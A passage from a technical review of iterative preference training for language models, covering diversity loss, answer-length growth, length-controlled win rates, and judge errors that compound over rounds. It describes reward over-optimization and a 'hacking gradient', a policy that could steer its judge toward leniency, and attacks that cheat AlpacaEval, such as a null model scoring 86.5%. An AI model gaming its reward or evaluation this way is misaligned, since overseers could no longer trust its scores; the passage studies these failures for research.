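Variety rose by 13% to 45%, but the model did not solve more problems in 50 attempts. More varied solutions are useful if people want to read different approaches. A team that wants accuracy should measure success over many attempts directly, because variety scores are a poor substitute.

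SFT also reduces diversity, sometimes more than DPO does. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models through successive training stages on 15 tasks. In the line trained to reason at length, SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity, leaving little for DPO to remove. In the line trained for direct instructions, SFT removed 38%, and the main collapse came with DPO. On a few mathematics and programming tasks, DPO restored a little diversity. Measuring diversity only from the first DPO round onward can therefore miss much of the loss or lead researchers to attribute it to the wrong stage.

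The problems can also become repetitive if a model helps to create them. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that R-Zero, an earlier self-play method of this kind, averaged 49.1 on mathematics tests after three rounds but fell to 42.9 by the fifth. A version that penalized repeated problems and repeated skills kept improving, reaching 52.6. This setting is related to DPO on a fixed set of prompts but not identical to it. The same risk applies, however, whenever a model generates each round's prompts.

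### Skills that fade and rounds that stall

Meta's Llama 2 team reported an early case of lost skills in 2023. They fine-tuned successive versions of the model on the best of several sampled answers, as ranked by a reward model. At one point they used only samples from the previous version, and the model improved overall but got worse at some things, such as writing rhyming lines of poetry. The team went back to including top-scoring samples from all earlier versions and wrote that this solved the problem, though they gave no figures.

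One of Qin and colleagues' DPO variants roughly tests the same remedy, since it reuses old answers without selecting for variety. With 10 new answers per problem, reuse raised MATH accuracy from 17.6% to 19.4% with one attempt per problem and from 58.0% to 61.0% with 50. It made almost no difference with 50 new answers, or on GSM8K with either number. Old samples may be most useful when each round produces few new ones. These experiments did not test whether old samples also prevent the loss of skills outside the training task, which was Llama 2's problem.

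A run can also almost stop changing the model. *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization* (Yang, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that the log-probabilities of generated answers barely changed between rounds after the first round of SPIN on Zephyr-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B. It attributes this to a large initial gap between the human and generated answers, which would leave little gradient. That explanation does not fit SPIN's loss, because resetting the reference model returns every pair's margin to zero, however far apart the raw log-probabilities are.

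Their remedy, DNPO, adds trainable noise to the reference model's scores for the rejected answer. On average, this lowers the reference's probability for that answer, which makes the starting margin negative. If the noise lowers the log-probability by 10 and β = 0.1, the margin starts at −1 and the pair's weight is 0.73 instead of 0.5 (own calculation). The pair then produces larger updates for longer. This could help restart a stalled run whatever caused the stall, but it also increases the pressure on rejected answers that drives squeezing.

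DNPO also has GPT-4o-mini score both answers and swaps the labels when the model's answer is better. About 30% of SPIN's generated answers scored at least as high as the human ones. One of the paper's example prompts asks for a review of a recently bought piece of clothing. The dataset answer says the writer cannot buy or review clothes, while the model describes a blouse it claims to have bought. Yang and colleagues count the model's answer as better. It follows the instruction more closely, but training on such pairs would teach the model to invent personal experiences.

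SPIN and DNPO both began with the same round of SPIN on 20,000 UltraChat prompts. Zephyr-7B-SFT started with an average score of 58.7% on six tasks. SPIN raised it to 59.6% in round 1, but it fell back to 58.6% by round 3, while DNPO reached 61.2% by round 4. Llama-3.2-3B started at 51.4% and finished at 52.8% with DNPO and 51.7% with SPIN. In separate tests on the Zephyr model, noise helped most in round 2 and relabelling in round 3. The noise is more interesting because relabelling gives DNPO an outside judge that SPIN lacks.

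Another difficulty is that long answers are often partly correct, but a preference label applies to the whole text. Wenjie Liao, Xiaohui Song and Haonan Lu address this for summaries in *DRIFT* (2026), which is unrelated to the earlier method of the same name based on users' dissatisfaction. They leave out of the SPIN loss the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both the human and generated summaries. If the human summary is "The meeting moved to Friday at noon" and the model writes "Monday" instead of "Friday", only those two words count toward the loss.

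In ordinary DPO, the words before the two answers first differ have the same probability in both, so they cancel in the margin. Shared words after that point, such as "at noon", do not cancel because they follow "Friday" in one answer and "Monday" in the other. Without masking, training also penalizes these correct words in the rejected answer (own analysis). DRIFT's second loss term rewards the model for giving each word of the human summary a high probability somewhere in its output.

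The table gives average ROUGE-1 scores, which measure word overlap with the human summary, for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on five summarization datasets.

| | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 44.00 | 46.03 | 46.14 | 46.11 | 44.86 |
| DRIFT | 44.00 | 47.29 | 48.35 | 48.60 | 48.74 |

SPIN stalled after the first round and lost more than half of its gain in the fourth. DRIFT kept improving, though its first-round gain without masking was still about three quarters of the gain with it (own calculation). The word-level term also trains directly for the kind of overlap that ROUGE measures, so the scores may overstate how much better the summaries are.

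The researchers report that general abilities held steady or improved. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the average of five general tests rose from 60.5 to 61.9 over four rounds, but only because TruthfulQA rose by 10.8 points. The average of the other four fell from 67.4 to 66.4 (own calculation), and MMLU declined in every round.

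## Answers that grow longer each round

In many runs on chat tasks, answers grow longer with each round. Win rates tend to rise as well, because most judges favour longer answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues recorded both in their Llama 3.1 8B runs, where GPT-4o compared each model's AlpacaEval 2 answers with GPT-4-Turbo's.

| | Average length, characters | Win rate, % | Length-controlled win rate, % |
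|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 1,324 | 5.96 | 8.73 |
| Self-rewarding, round 1 | 1,567 | 10.99 | 13.29 |
| Self-rewarding, round 2 | 1,789 | 15.71 | 17.00 |
| Self-rewarding, round 3 | 1,865 | 17.08 | 17.54 |
| Self-rewarding, round 4 | 1,882 | 19.69 | 19.92 |
| Temporal method, round 1 | 1,820 | 19.07 | 20.48 |
| Temporal method, round 2 | 2,063 | 29.44 | 27.94 |

Plain self-rewarding lengthened answers by about 9% a round on average. Most of the growth came in the first two rounds (18% and 14%), and it had slowed to 1% by the fourth. The temporal method made answers 56% longer in two rounds, each of which includes two training runs. Self-rewarding raised the win rate by 13.7 points, or 11.2 when controlling for length, and the temporal method raised it by 23.5 points, or 19.2 when controlling for length. The length-controlled gains were therefore about four fifths of the raw gains (own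 calculations).

Other runs keep far less of their gain in win rate after controlling for length. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran three rounds of self-rewarding on Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the average answer grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. The win rate rose in every round, from 16.1% to 28.4%. The length-controlled win rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in round 1, then fell to 24.0%. Its net gain of 0.5 points was only 4% of the 12.3-point gain in the raw win rate (own calculation).

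### How the adjustment works

The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a logistic regression to the judge's decisions:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta\text{len}}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here θ is the model's general strength relative to the opponent, Δlen is the difference in length between their answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the model's results, and the tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, $\gamma_x$. The adjusted score is the average of the predictions over all 805 instructions with the length term set to zero.

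If θ is −1.2, φ is 0.8, the difficulty term is zero, and an answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's, the predicted chance of winning is 36%. Removing the length term lowers it to 23% (own illustration). The adjustment usually raises the score of a model that writes less than its opponent, as it did for the SFT model in the table. GPT-4-Turbo's answers average 2,049 characters.

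Dubois and colleagues tested the method by asking models to be concise or detailed. GPT-4-Turbo's ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its adjusted rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. For an older GPT-4 model, however, the adjusted rate still ranged from 21.6% to 33.8%. Part of that range may reflect useful detail, but training this model only to write more could probably still raise its adjusted rate by several points.

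Deliberate attacks can raise the length-adjusted score much more. One attack cuts every answer to a few characters unless it is much better than the opponent's and about as long. The regression then attributes the losses to shortness and predicts good results at equal length. This raised one score from 3.7% to 25.9%, and a penalty on large values of φ reduced it to 12.2%. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reported a length-adjusted score of 86.5% for a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant answer to every instruction. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce either attack, but both show that the adjustment corrects only for length.

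### Why length compounds

The first cause is that judges tend to rank longer answers higher. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared answers to the same medical questions and found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a ranking 1.3 places higher. In simulated consultations, the difference was 1.7 to 3.0 places. Longer answers may sometimes deserve their higher rank, but *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred clinical answers were systematically longer even when they were no safer.

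Choosing the best and worst of several sampled answers amplifies a judge's mild preference for length. Suppose the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with length, and lengths have a standard deviation of 25% of their mean. The highest-scoring of seven answers is then about 10% longer than average, and the lowest-scoring about 10% shorter. If each round raised the model's average length to that of its chosen answers, answers would be 46% longer after four rounds (own calculation).

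The DPO loss can also make answers longer. *SteadyThought* (2026) attributes this to the log-probability ratios, which are summed over tokens, so the preference signal depends on length. If every token in a chosen answer gains 0.01 in log-probability, a 400-token answer contributes 4 to the sum and a 200-token answer contributes 2. Each token before the end of a chosen answer also trains the model to continue instead of stopping. Rejected answers have the opposite effect, but the training to continue is stronger if chosen answers are longer on average (own analysis).

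Training can make a model's answers much longer than those in the data. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, ran ordinary DPO on two datasets in which the preferred answers were only 5% and 8% longer than the rejected ones. The trained models' answers were about twice as long on average as those in the datasets.

In an iterative run, each round samples answers from the wordier model that the previous round produced, so selection starts from a higher average length. In the original self-rewarding experiment by Yuan and colleagues, average length rose by 42% in the first round and by 64% in the second (own calculation).

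*AIPO* compares one round of training Mistral-7B-Instruct on existing answers from the UltraFeedback dataset with one round on the model's own answers to the same prompts, using PairRM as the judge both times. Using the model's own answers raised the average length from 1,623 to 2,198 characters. It also raised the win rate by 8.8 points, but only by 2.9 after adjusting for length. The two answers in each pair were also more alike, with a similarity of 0.86 compared with 0.64. The researchers suspect that such pairs are hard to rank and that DPO overreacts to small differences between them. If the pairs are hard to rank, a judge's preference for longer answers is more likely to decide the label.

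The severity of the length problem also depends on the starting model. In the *AIPO* experiments, it was generally milder in stronger models and severe in two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct. This may help explain why Zhou and colleagues' run did so much worse than the one on Llama 3.1 8B.

### Changing the loss

Park and colleagues subtract α times an answer's length in tokens from its reward. The usual DPO derivation then gives

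$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(m + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\big]$$

where $m$ is the DPO margin. The plus sign may look wrong for a penalty. It works because a longer chosen answer starts with part of its margin already in place, so the pair gets less weight. With α = 0.02, a chosen answer that is 50 tokens longer has a starting weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5, and one that is 50 tokens shorter has a weight of 0.73. Fifty extra tokens are then worthwhile only if the judge would prefer the longer answer at least 73% of the time (own calculations).

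In Park and colleagues' single-round tests, the penalty shortened answers without significantly changing the win rate at the same β. Raising β can also shorten answers from ordinary DPO, but at equal length the penalized models had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, applied this loss over three rounds to OpenChat-3.5, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B. Round 1 used existing answers and no penalty. Later rounds set α to 0.02. In those rounds, the checkpoint wrote two answers to each prompt, and the reward model Starling-RM-34B picked the better one.

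| | Length, characters | Win rate, % | Length-controlled, % | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,376 | 12.4 | 17.7 | 13.0 | 6.59 |
| Three rounds, no penalty | about 5,600 | 57.6 | 45.5 | 18.1 | 6.41 |
| Three rounds, with penalty | 2,045 | 50.3 | 50.5 | 20.7 | 7.02 |

The penalty lowered the raw win rate by 7 points and improved every other score in the table. The 45.5% for the run without a penalty is also doubtful. That run's answers were almost three times as long as GPT-4-Turbo's, so few comparisons were near equal length and the regression relied on extrapolation.

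The penalty may have reduced accuracy in mathematics. GSM8K accuracy fell from 73.7% after round 1 to 65.8% after round 3, with nearly all of the drop in round 2. The penalty and training on the model's own answers both began in that round, and the paper gives no GSM8K score for the run without a penalty, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

The AIPO loss reaches a similar result indirectly. Let $s_{\text{ref}}$ be the chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected answer's, both under the reference model. The loss is

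$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AIPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(m - \alpha\beta\, s_{\text{ref}}\big)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{|y_w|}\right]$$

The last term is the likelihood term that Pang and colleagues used for reasoning. Longer answers usually have lower log-probabilities because they contain more tokens, so $s_{\text{ref}}$ is often negative when the chosen answer is longer. With $s_{\text{ref}}$ = −20, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the pair's starting weight is again 0.27 (own calculation). The correlation between $s_{\text{ref}}$ and the difference in length is only −0.47, so the loss also gives less weight to some chosen answers that are short but unusual.

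On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AIPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.2% with answers of 1,977 characters, compared with 38.8% and 2,066 characters for SPPO. It also scored higher than SPPO on Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, but its answers were 12% and 10% longer. These chat benchmarks show almost no loss in quality, though the comparison slightly favours AIPO because its results come from the checkpoint with the best Arena-Hard score. AIPO seems to produce better answers at a given length, but it does not reliably produce shorter ones.

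Another approach is to replace the summed log-probability with an average per token. *SimPO* (2024) does this and also drops the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

The constant γ is a target margin. Without the division by length, the model learned poorly from pairs whose chosen answer was shorter, and its rewards rose strongly with length. Averaging over length fixed both problems in a single round of training. In *AIPO*'s iterative comparison, however, SimPO improved quickly but wrote much longer answers than the other methods. Averaging removes the loss's dependence on length, but the labels still reflect the judge's preference for longer answers, which affects training again in every round.

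*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reduces the influence of the extra text in the longer answer of each pair. It reports answers that were 10% to 40% shorter and performed better, particularly in reasoning, but it tested ordinary DPO rather than repeated rounds.

### Changing the pairs

A team can instead keep the loss and correct the choice of answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* treats answers with nearly equal scores as equally good. If a prompt's scores run from $S_{\min}$ to $S_{\max}$, the chosen answer is the shortest one that scores at least

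$$S_{\max} - \rho\,(S_{\max} - S_{\min})$$

The rejected answer is the longest one within the same distance of the lowest score. With scores from 3.8 to 4.8 and ρ = 0.1, any answer above 4.7 can become the chosen one. A larger ρ favours brevity more strongly but weakens the contrast in quality. The two answers' scores differ by at least $1 - 2\rho$ of the full range, which is 80% at ρ = 0.1 and 20% at ρ = 0.4 (own calculation).

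The researchers tested several values in the fourth round of self-rewarding on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, starting each time from the same round-3 checkpoint.

| Rule | Length, characters | Win rate, % | Length-controlled, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length rule (ρ = 0) | 2,063 | 36.1 | 34.7 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 2,005 | 35.4 | 35.5 |
| ρ = 0.3 | 1,806 | 32.0 | 35.8 |
| Filter for answers over 2,500 characters | 1,982 | 33.3 | 32.9 |

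At ρ = 0.3, answers were 12% shorter and the raw win rate fell by 4 points. The adjusted win rate rose by about 1 point, which is within sampling error for 805 instructions (own estimate). The simple filter lowered both rates. Meta-rewarding needed ρ = 0.4 to keep the average near 2,000 characters, perhaps because its judge gave so many answers almost the same score.

Zhou and colleagues subtract a multiple of each answer's length from the judge's score before choosing the pairs. In their third round on Mistral-7B, this shortened answers from 2,083 to 1,941 characters and raised the length-controlled win rate from 23.4% to 24.9%. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), a similar penalty cut the average length under iterative DPO only from 1,709 to 1,689 and lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 13.1 to 12.2. The paper's own method, which aims to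 keep the mix of preferred qualities from shifting during training, shortened answers more.

The penalty in the loss is the remedy with the clearest evidence over repeated rounds, because Liu, Zhou and colleagues compared full runs with and without it. The rule for near-equal answers is easier to add to an existing pipeline, and a small ρ sacrifices little answer quality.

### When longer answers are better

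A longer answer can contain more useful information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, with GPT-4 as both writer and judge. An answer pasted three times lost to the original more often than it won, and padding an answer with broad, unrelated details also lowered its win rate. Asking for a thorough answer raised the win rate, and asking for a brief one lowered it. The judge seems to have rewarded added information more than length itself.

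Strict corrections for length can do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites 2025 research on two ways of making a reward model less sensitive to length. Both lowered the model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

In reasoning tasks, the model needs some of the extra text to reach the right answer. *MetaCtrl* (2026) trained a separate controller to manage how long reasoning models think. The best setting shortened their output by 42% to 65% and raised accuracy on all five benchmarks in that test. Doubling the reward for brevity shortened the output further but lowered accuracy.

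An increase in answer length during reinforcement learning is weak evidence that longer reasoning helps. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that standard GRPO gives longer answers smaller gradients, so it penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones. This encourages length even if the extra steps are useless.

Correlations between length and quality can also mislead when a third factor affects both. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7's estimates were less biased after longer reasoning on eight of nine questions. But models also reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold that conflicted with their values. The first estimate could therefore explain both the longer reasoning and the lower bias.

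### Comparing answers of equal length

Comparing answers of similar length separates better answers from merely longer ones more directly than a regression does. Hu and colleagues' benchmark, AdapAlpaca, keeps reference answers of several lengths and compares each new answer with one in the same length range. Hu and colleagues used it to test Tülu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters before and after DPO. DPO improved the models on both AdapAlpaca and ordinary AlpacaEval, but the gains were larger on AlpacaEval, so longer answers accounted for part of the apparent improvement.

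A team can compare two checkpoints from the same run by sampling several answers from each and keeping the pairs whose lengths differ by less than 10%. If only 160 of 805 prompts yield such a pair, the win rate has a standard error of about 4 points (own calculation), so a small improvement would be hard to detect. These pairs can also be unrepresentative, because they may match the old checkpoint's longest answers with the new one's shortest.

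Giving both checkpoints the same word limit avoids this problem if both obey the limit. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) added limits to AlpacaEval prompts and counted any answer over the limit as a loss. GPT-4-Turbo exceeded almost half of the limits. To improve compliance, the paper also added limits to the training prompts and relabeled a preferred answer as rejected if it was too long. This lets the user choose the length, and the trained models exceeded fewer limits and won more comparisons.

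The judge needs a separate test. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests judges on school mathematics, where a correct answer can be short or very long. A judge may reasonably prefer a fuller explanation, but it fails the test if added words make it choose a wrong answer over a right one.

If a new checkpoint still wins when the answers are of equal length, its answers have improved in some way other than length. If its lead disappears, the gain came from the extra text, and the team still has to find out whether that text is useful. For mathematics, a checker can show whether cutting the extra text lowers accuracy. For open-ended answers, people can compare the full version with a shortened one and mark anything important missing from the shorter one.

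## Errors in the judge that compound over rounds

Every judge overrates some answers and underrates others. For example, a judge may overrate long answers. Training builds these mistakes into the model, so the next round's answers come from a model that has already moved toward whatever the judge overrates.

### How an error enters the next round

The judge's score for an answer is the sum of the answer's true value $U$ and an error $\epsilon$:

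$$r_t(x,y) = U(x,y) + \epsilon_t(x,y)$$

Training uses only the judge's score, which is the sum of an answer's true value and the judge's error, so the gradient of the average score has one part for each. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, call the error part the hacking gradient. It makes the model more likely to give answers that the judge greatly overrates. These answers are often unlike any the judge was trained on, so its training hasn't corrected their scores.

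In iterative DPO, the judge's error enters through the choice of pairs. Suppose the true value of a prompt's answers has a standard deviation of 1 and the judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest-scoring of seven answers then scores 1.51 above average, of which 1.21 is true value and 0.30 is error. If the answers grow more alike in later rounds and the standard deviation of their true value falls to 0.5, the top answer scores only 0.96 above average, and half of that is error (own calculation). The same judge then gives less reliable labels.

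Whether errors add up depends on how persistent they are. If the reference model resets each round and every round reaches its exact optimum, the log-odds of two answers change over $T$ rounds by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(T\,\Delta U + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta\epsilon_t\Big)$$

Judge errors that are independent from round to round partly cancel. Their sum over $T$ rounds grows only with $\sqrt{T}$, and they mostly slow training. An error that the judge repeats every round grows with $T$, as fast as the true difference between the answers, and can push training in the wrong direction. Suppose one answer is better by 1, but the judge always overrates the other by 1.5. At β = 1, the worse answer's probability rises from 50% to 62% after one round and 82% after three (own calculation).

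### Over-optimization within one run

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the problem without collecting human labels by using a fixed gold reward model to label the proxy's training data. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how, when the proxy stays fixed, its score usually keeps rising while the gold score improves for a while and then often falls. Larger proxy models and more training data reduce the effect.

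In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in methods that have no separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses at seven values of β. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell. Runs with a weak KL constraint often peaked a quarter of the way through the first epoch. The smallest model declined almost immediately, and IPO was the least affected loss.

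A formula from the earlier work by Gao and colleagues fitted these curves well. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ as fitted constants, the gain is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

It peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL at the peak (own calculation). The training statistics were little use for predicting the decline. For DPO, neither the loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking pairs was much related to the win rate.

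These runs used fixed pairs and a single epoch, so they show only how far one round can overshoot. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 used repeated rounds.

### Retraining the judge each round

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, retrained the judge in each of four rounds. The current policy, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, generated pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled them. The researchers trained a new judge with only 70 million parameters on these labels, then trained the policy against that judge for 6,000 steps of PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF.

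With the first round's judge, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL from the SFT model exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the SFT model kept a positive gold score even at high KL. The best version trained each judge on the labels from all rounds so far. Improvement slowed after the third round, and slight over-optimization remained.

The pooled version also had 4,000 labelled pairs by round 4, compared with 1,000 for the alternatives. A version that sampled 1,000 pairs from all rounds did only slightly better than one that used the latest 1,000, so the number of labels probably mattered more than their age. Averaging the scores or weights of successive judges was no better than using the latest judge. But with judges of 160 million parameters, combining their scores worked almost as well as pooling the data.

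A better judge could not always repair a policy that had already gone wrong. When each round continued from the last policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in rounds 3 and 4. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to lost variety, which leaves fewer alternatives to try. Starting from a blend of earlier policies worked better but did not fix the worst runs.

This result is a warning for iterative DPO, which usually continues from the latest checkpoint. But the experiment used a very weak KL penalty, and a short DPO run may never drift far enough to fail in this way. The retrained judges also received fresh labels from the gold model every round, a correction that is missing when a team keeps one reward model throughout or lets the policy grade itself.

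### Alignment collapse and a proposed correction

Retraining can also come too late, because by the time the judge has corrected its scores for one kind of overrated answer, the policy may have moved on to another. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure alignment collapse and analyse it as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy, with weights $\theta$, leads by writing the answers the judge will train on. The judge follows by fitting its own weights, $\phi^*(\theta)$, to those answers.

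Let $J(\theta,\phi)$ be the policy's average reward minus the KL penalty. By the chain rule, its full gradient is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the judge as fixed. The second is the steering term, which accounts for how the policy's answers will change the judge. Ordinary iterative training leaves it out. Including it is equivalent to training on a modified reward:

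$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\, I(x,y) \big\rangle$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is how the judge's weights would shift if the answer had slightly more influence on the judge's training, and $\bar g$ is the direction of change in those weights that most raises the policy's average score. An answer gets a bonus if training the judge on it would raise the judge's scores for the policy's answers.

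Such a bonus need not favour better answers, since a policy could also raise its future scores by making the judge too lenient. The game maximizes the judge's reward, not true value, and the general theorems do not show that its solution is better for users. The practical method, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), is easier to justify because its approximations consider only how training on an answer changes that answer's own score. If the judge trains with a squared error, the correction is

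$$-\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\big\|^2$$

The correction lowers the scores of overrated answers and raises those of underrated ones, with the largest changes where the score is most sensitive to the judge's parameters. Suppose the judge gives 8 to an answer worth 5, and 7 to an answer worth 7. If the squared gradient is 4 for both and the correction has a weight of 0.1, the first score falls by 0.1 × 4 × 3 = 1.2 to 6.8. The second stays at 7, so the better answer now wins (own illustration).

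The formula requires the true value, which is normally unknown. A "lookahead" variant instead uses the change in an answer's score between the last two versions of the judge. If retraining lowered the score, the old score was probably too high, and the new score may still be too high.

Gauthier and colleagues first tested FPO in a small simulation with a known true value. Ordinary training approached the best solution and then drifted away, while FPO with access to the true value converged on it. Simpler remedies also helped. Enlarging the judge's two layers from 32 to 256 units largely prevented the collapse. Keeping all past training data let ordinary training approach the best solution, which agrees with the benefit Wolf and colleagues found from pooling labels.

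The language model test ran for 500 rounds. In each round, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote eight answers to one prompt and trained on the highest-scoring answer. On TruthfulQA, excluding ties, FPO with true preferences beat ordinary training in 63.2% of comparisons, and the lookahead version did so in 54.6%. Only the lookahead version is a fair test, because the other uses the true preferences to choose answers. The lookahead version had 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties in a single training run. A two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.06 (own calculation).

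The "true" preference in this test was an answer's likelihood under a frozen copy of the starting model. This measure rewarded staying close to that model, so the experiment provides little evidence about human preferences. The experiment also trained on single answers, so the effect of FPO on iterative DPO remains unknown.

### Random label errors and merged checkpoints

*TPMM-DPO* tests how errors accumulate in iterative DPO by deliberately swapping the labels on some pairs. Llama 3.2 3B was first fine-tuned on 10,000 examples from Anthropic's helpfulness data, then trained with three rounds of DPO on 12,000 examples. After each round, the policy wrote new answers, the reward model UltraRM-13B scored them to form pairs, and the labels on a random share of the pairs were swapped.

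The paper's remedy is to replace the reference model with a weighted average of the checkpoints so far:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} = \sum_i \alpha_i \theta_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

Training keeps the checkpoints frozen and adjusts only the weights $\alpha_i$ to raise the merged model's probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. An entropy term helps keep the weights from concentrating on a single checkpoint. The table gives win rates against the SFT model, with GPT-4.1-nano as judge. Both methods use the SFT model as the reference in round 1, so their results for that round are the same.

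| Labels flipped | Round 1, both | Plain, round 2 | Plain, round 3 | Merged, round 2 | Merged, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 46.4 |

With no labels flipped, plain iterative DPO improved in every round. With 10% of labels flipped, it peaked in round 2, though the later drop of 1.8 points could be due to chance. With 70% flipped, its score fell from 49.2% to 42.8%, which the paper presents as a sign that noise accumulates. But most labels in that run were reversed, so a model that learned from them successfully would also get worse, even if noise did not accumulate.

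Random flips act like the soft labels in DP3O. For a pair with a clear winner and a flip rate of $p$, the best margin is $\log[(1-p)/p]$, which is 2.2 at 10% flips, 0.85 at 30%, 0 at 50% and −0.85 at 70% (own calculation). The runs with 10% and 30% flipped are better tests of accumulated noise because the better answer was still labelled the winner more often than not.

The merged reference also helped when no labels were flipped. Its third-round lead was 6.9 points with no labels flipped, 8.7 with 10% flipped and 5.7 with 30% flipped. Most of the benefit therefore comes from something other than handling flipped labels, perhaps from the restraint that earlier checkpoints in the reference provide. Learned weights also seem to matter, since a simple average of the checkpoints reached only 63.7% with 10% flipped. The entropy setting behind the 68.4% was the best of six on the same measure,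 so that score may be slightly too high. Without merging, rDPO, which adjusts the loss for the flip rate, reached 65.9%.

The paper also reports a "gold" reward, but this is a proxy score because it comes from UltraRM-13B, the model that labelled the training pairs. With 10% of labels flipped, the score fell from 0.621 to 0.589 in the plain run's third round, and the win rate fell too. Over-optimization would normally raise the proxy score while true quality fell, so label noise or unstable training is a more likely cause of the drop.

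In a separate length-controlled comparison with GPT-4.1-nano's own answers, the decline was larger, from 28.7% to 23.4%, while the merged version reached 38.8%. This evidence is stronger because UltraRM-13B was not the judge. Random flips are still an easier problem than a biased judge, because a model cannot learn to write answers that cause them.

### When the model judges itself

A self-judging model uses the same knowledge to write and to grade. If it has learned a false date, it can include the date in an answer and then mark the answer as accurate. More rounds do not expose the mistake, because every grade comes from a checkpoint of the same model.

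Models also tend to prefer their own writing. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) cites earlier research that found a linear correlation between how well models recognize their own text and how strongly they favour it. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), this bias grows with model size and further training, and persists when the judge is not told who wrote an answer.

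In ordinary self-rewarding, both answers come from the same checkpoint, so the judge's bias toward its own answers cancels out if it raises both scores equally. The bias matters more when a checkpoint compares its answers with those of a teacher or the initial model, because it may choose its own answer for its familiar style.

Disagreement between different judgments from the same model may be a warning sign. Zhou and colleagues compared two kinds of judgment from a self-rewarding Mistral-7B. One was the explicit grade it gave an answer when prompted, and the other was its implicit DPO reward, the change in the answer's log-probability relative to a reference model. The two disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs in every round, about the rate expected by chance. If their errors were independent, at least one of them must have been right only about half the time (own calculation). On RewardBench,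 a test of reward models, the explicit grades were right only about half the time.

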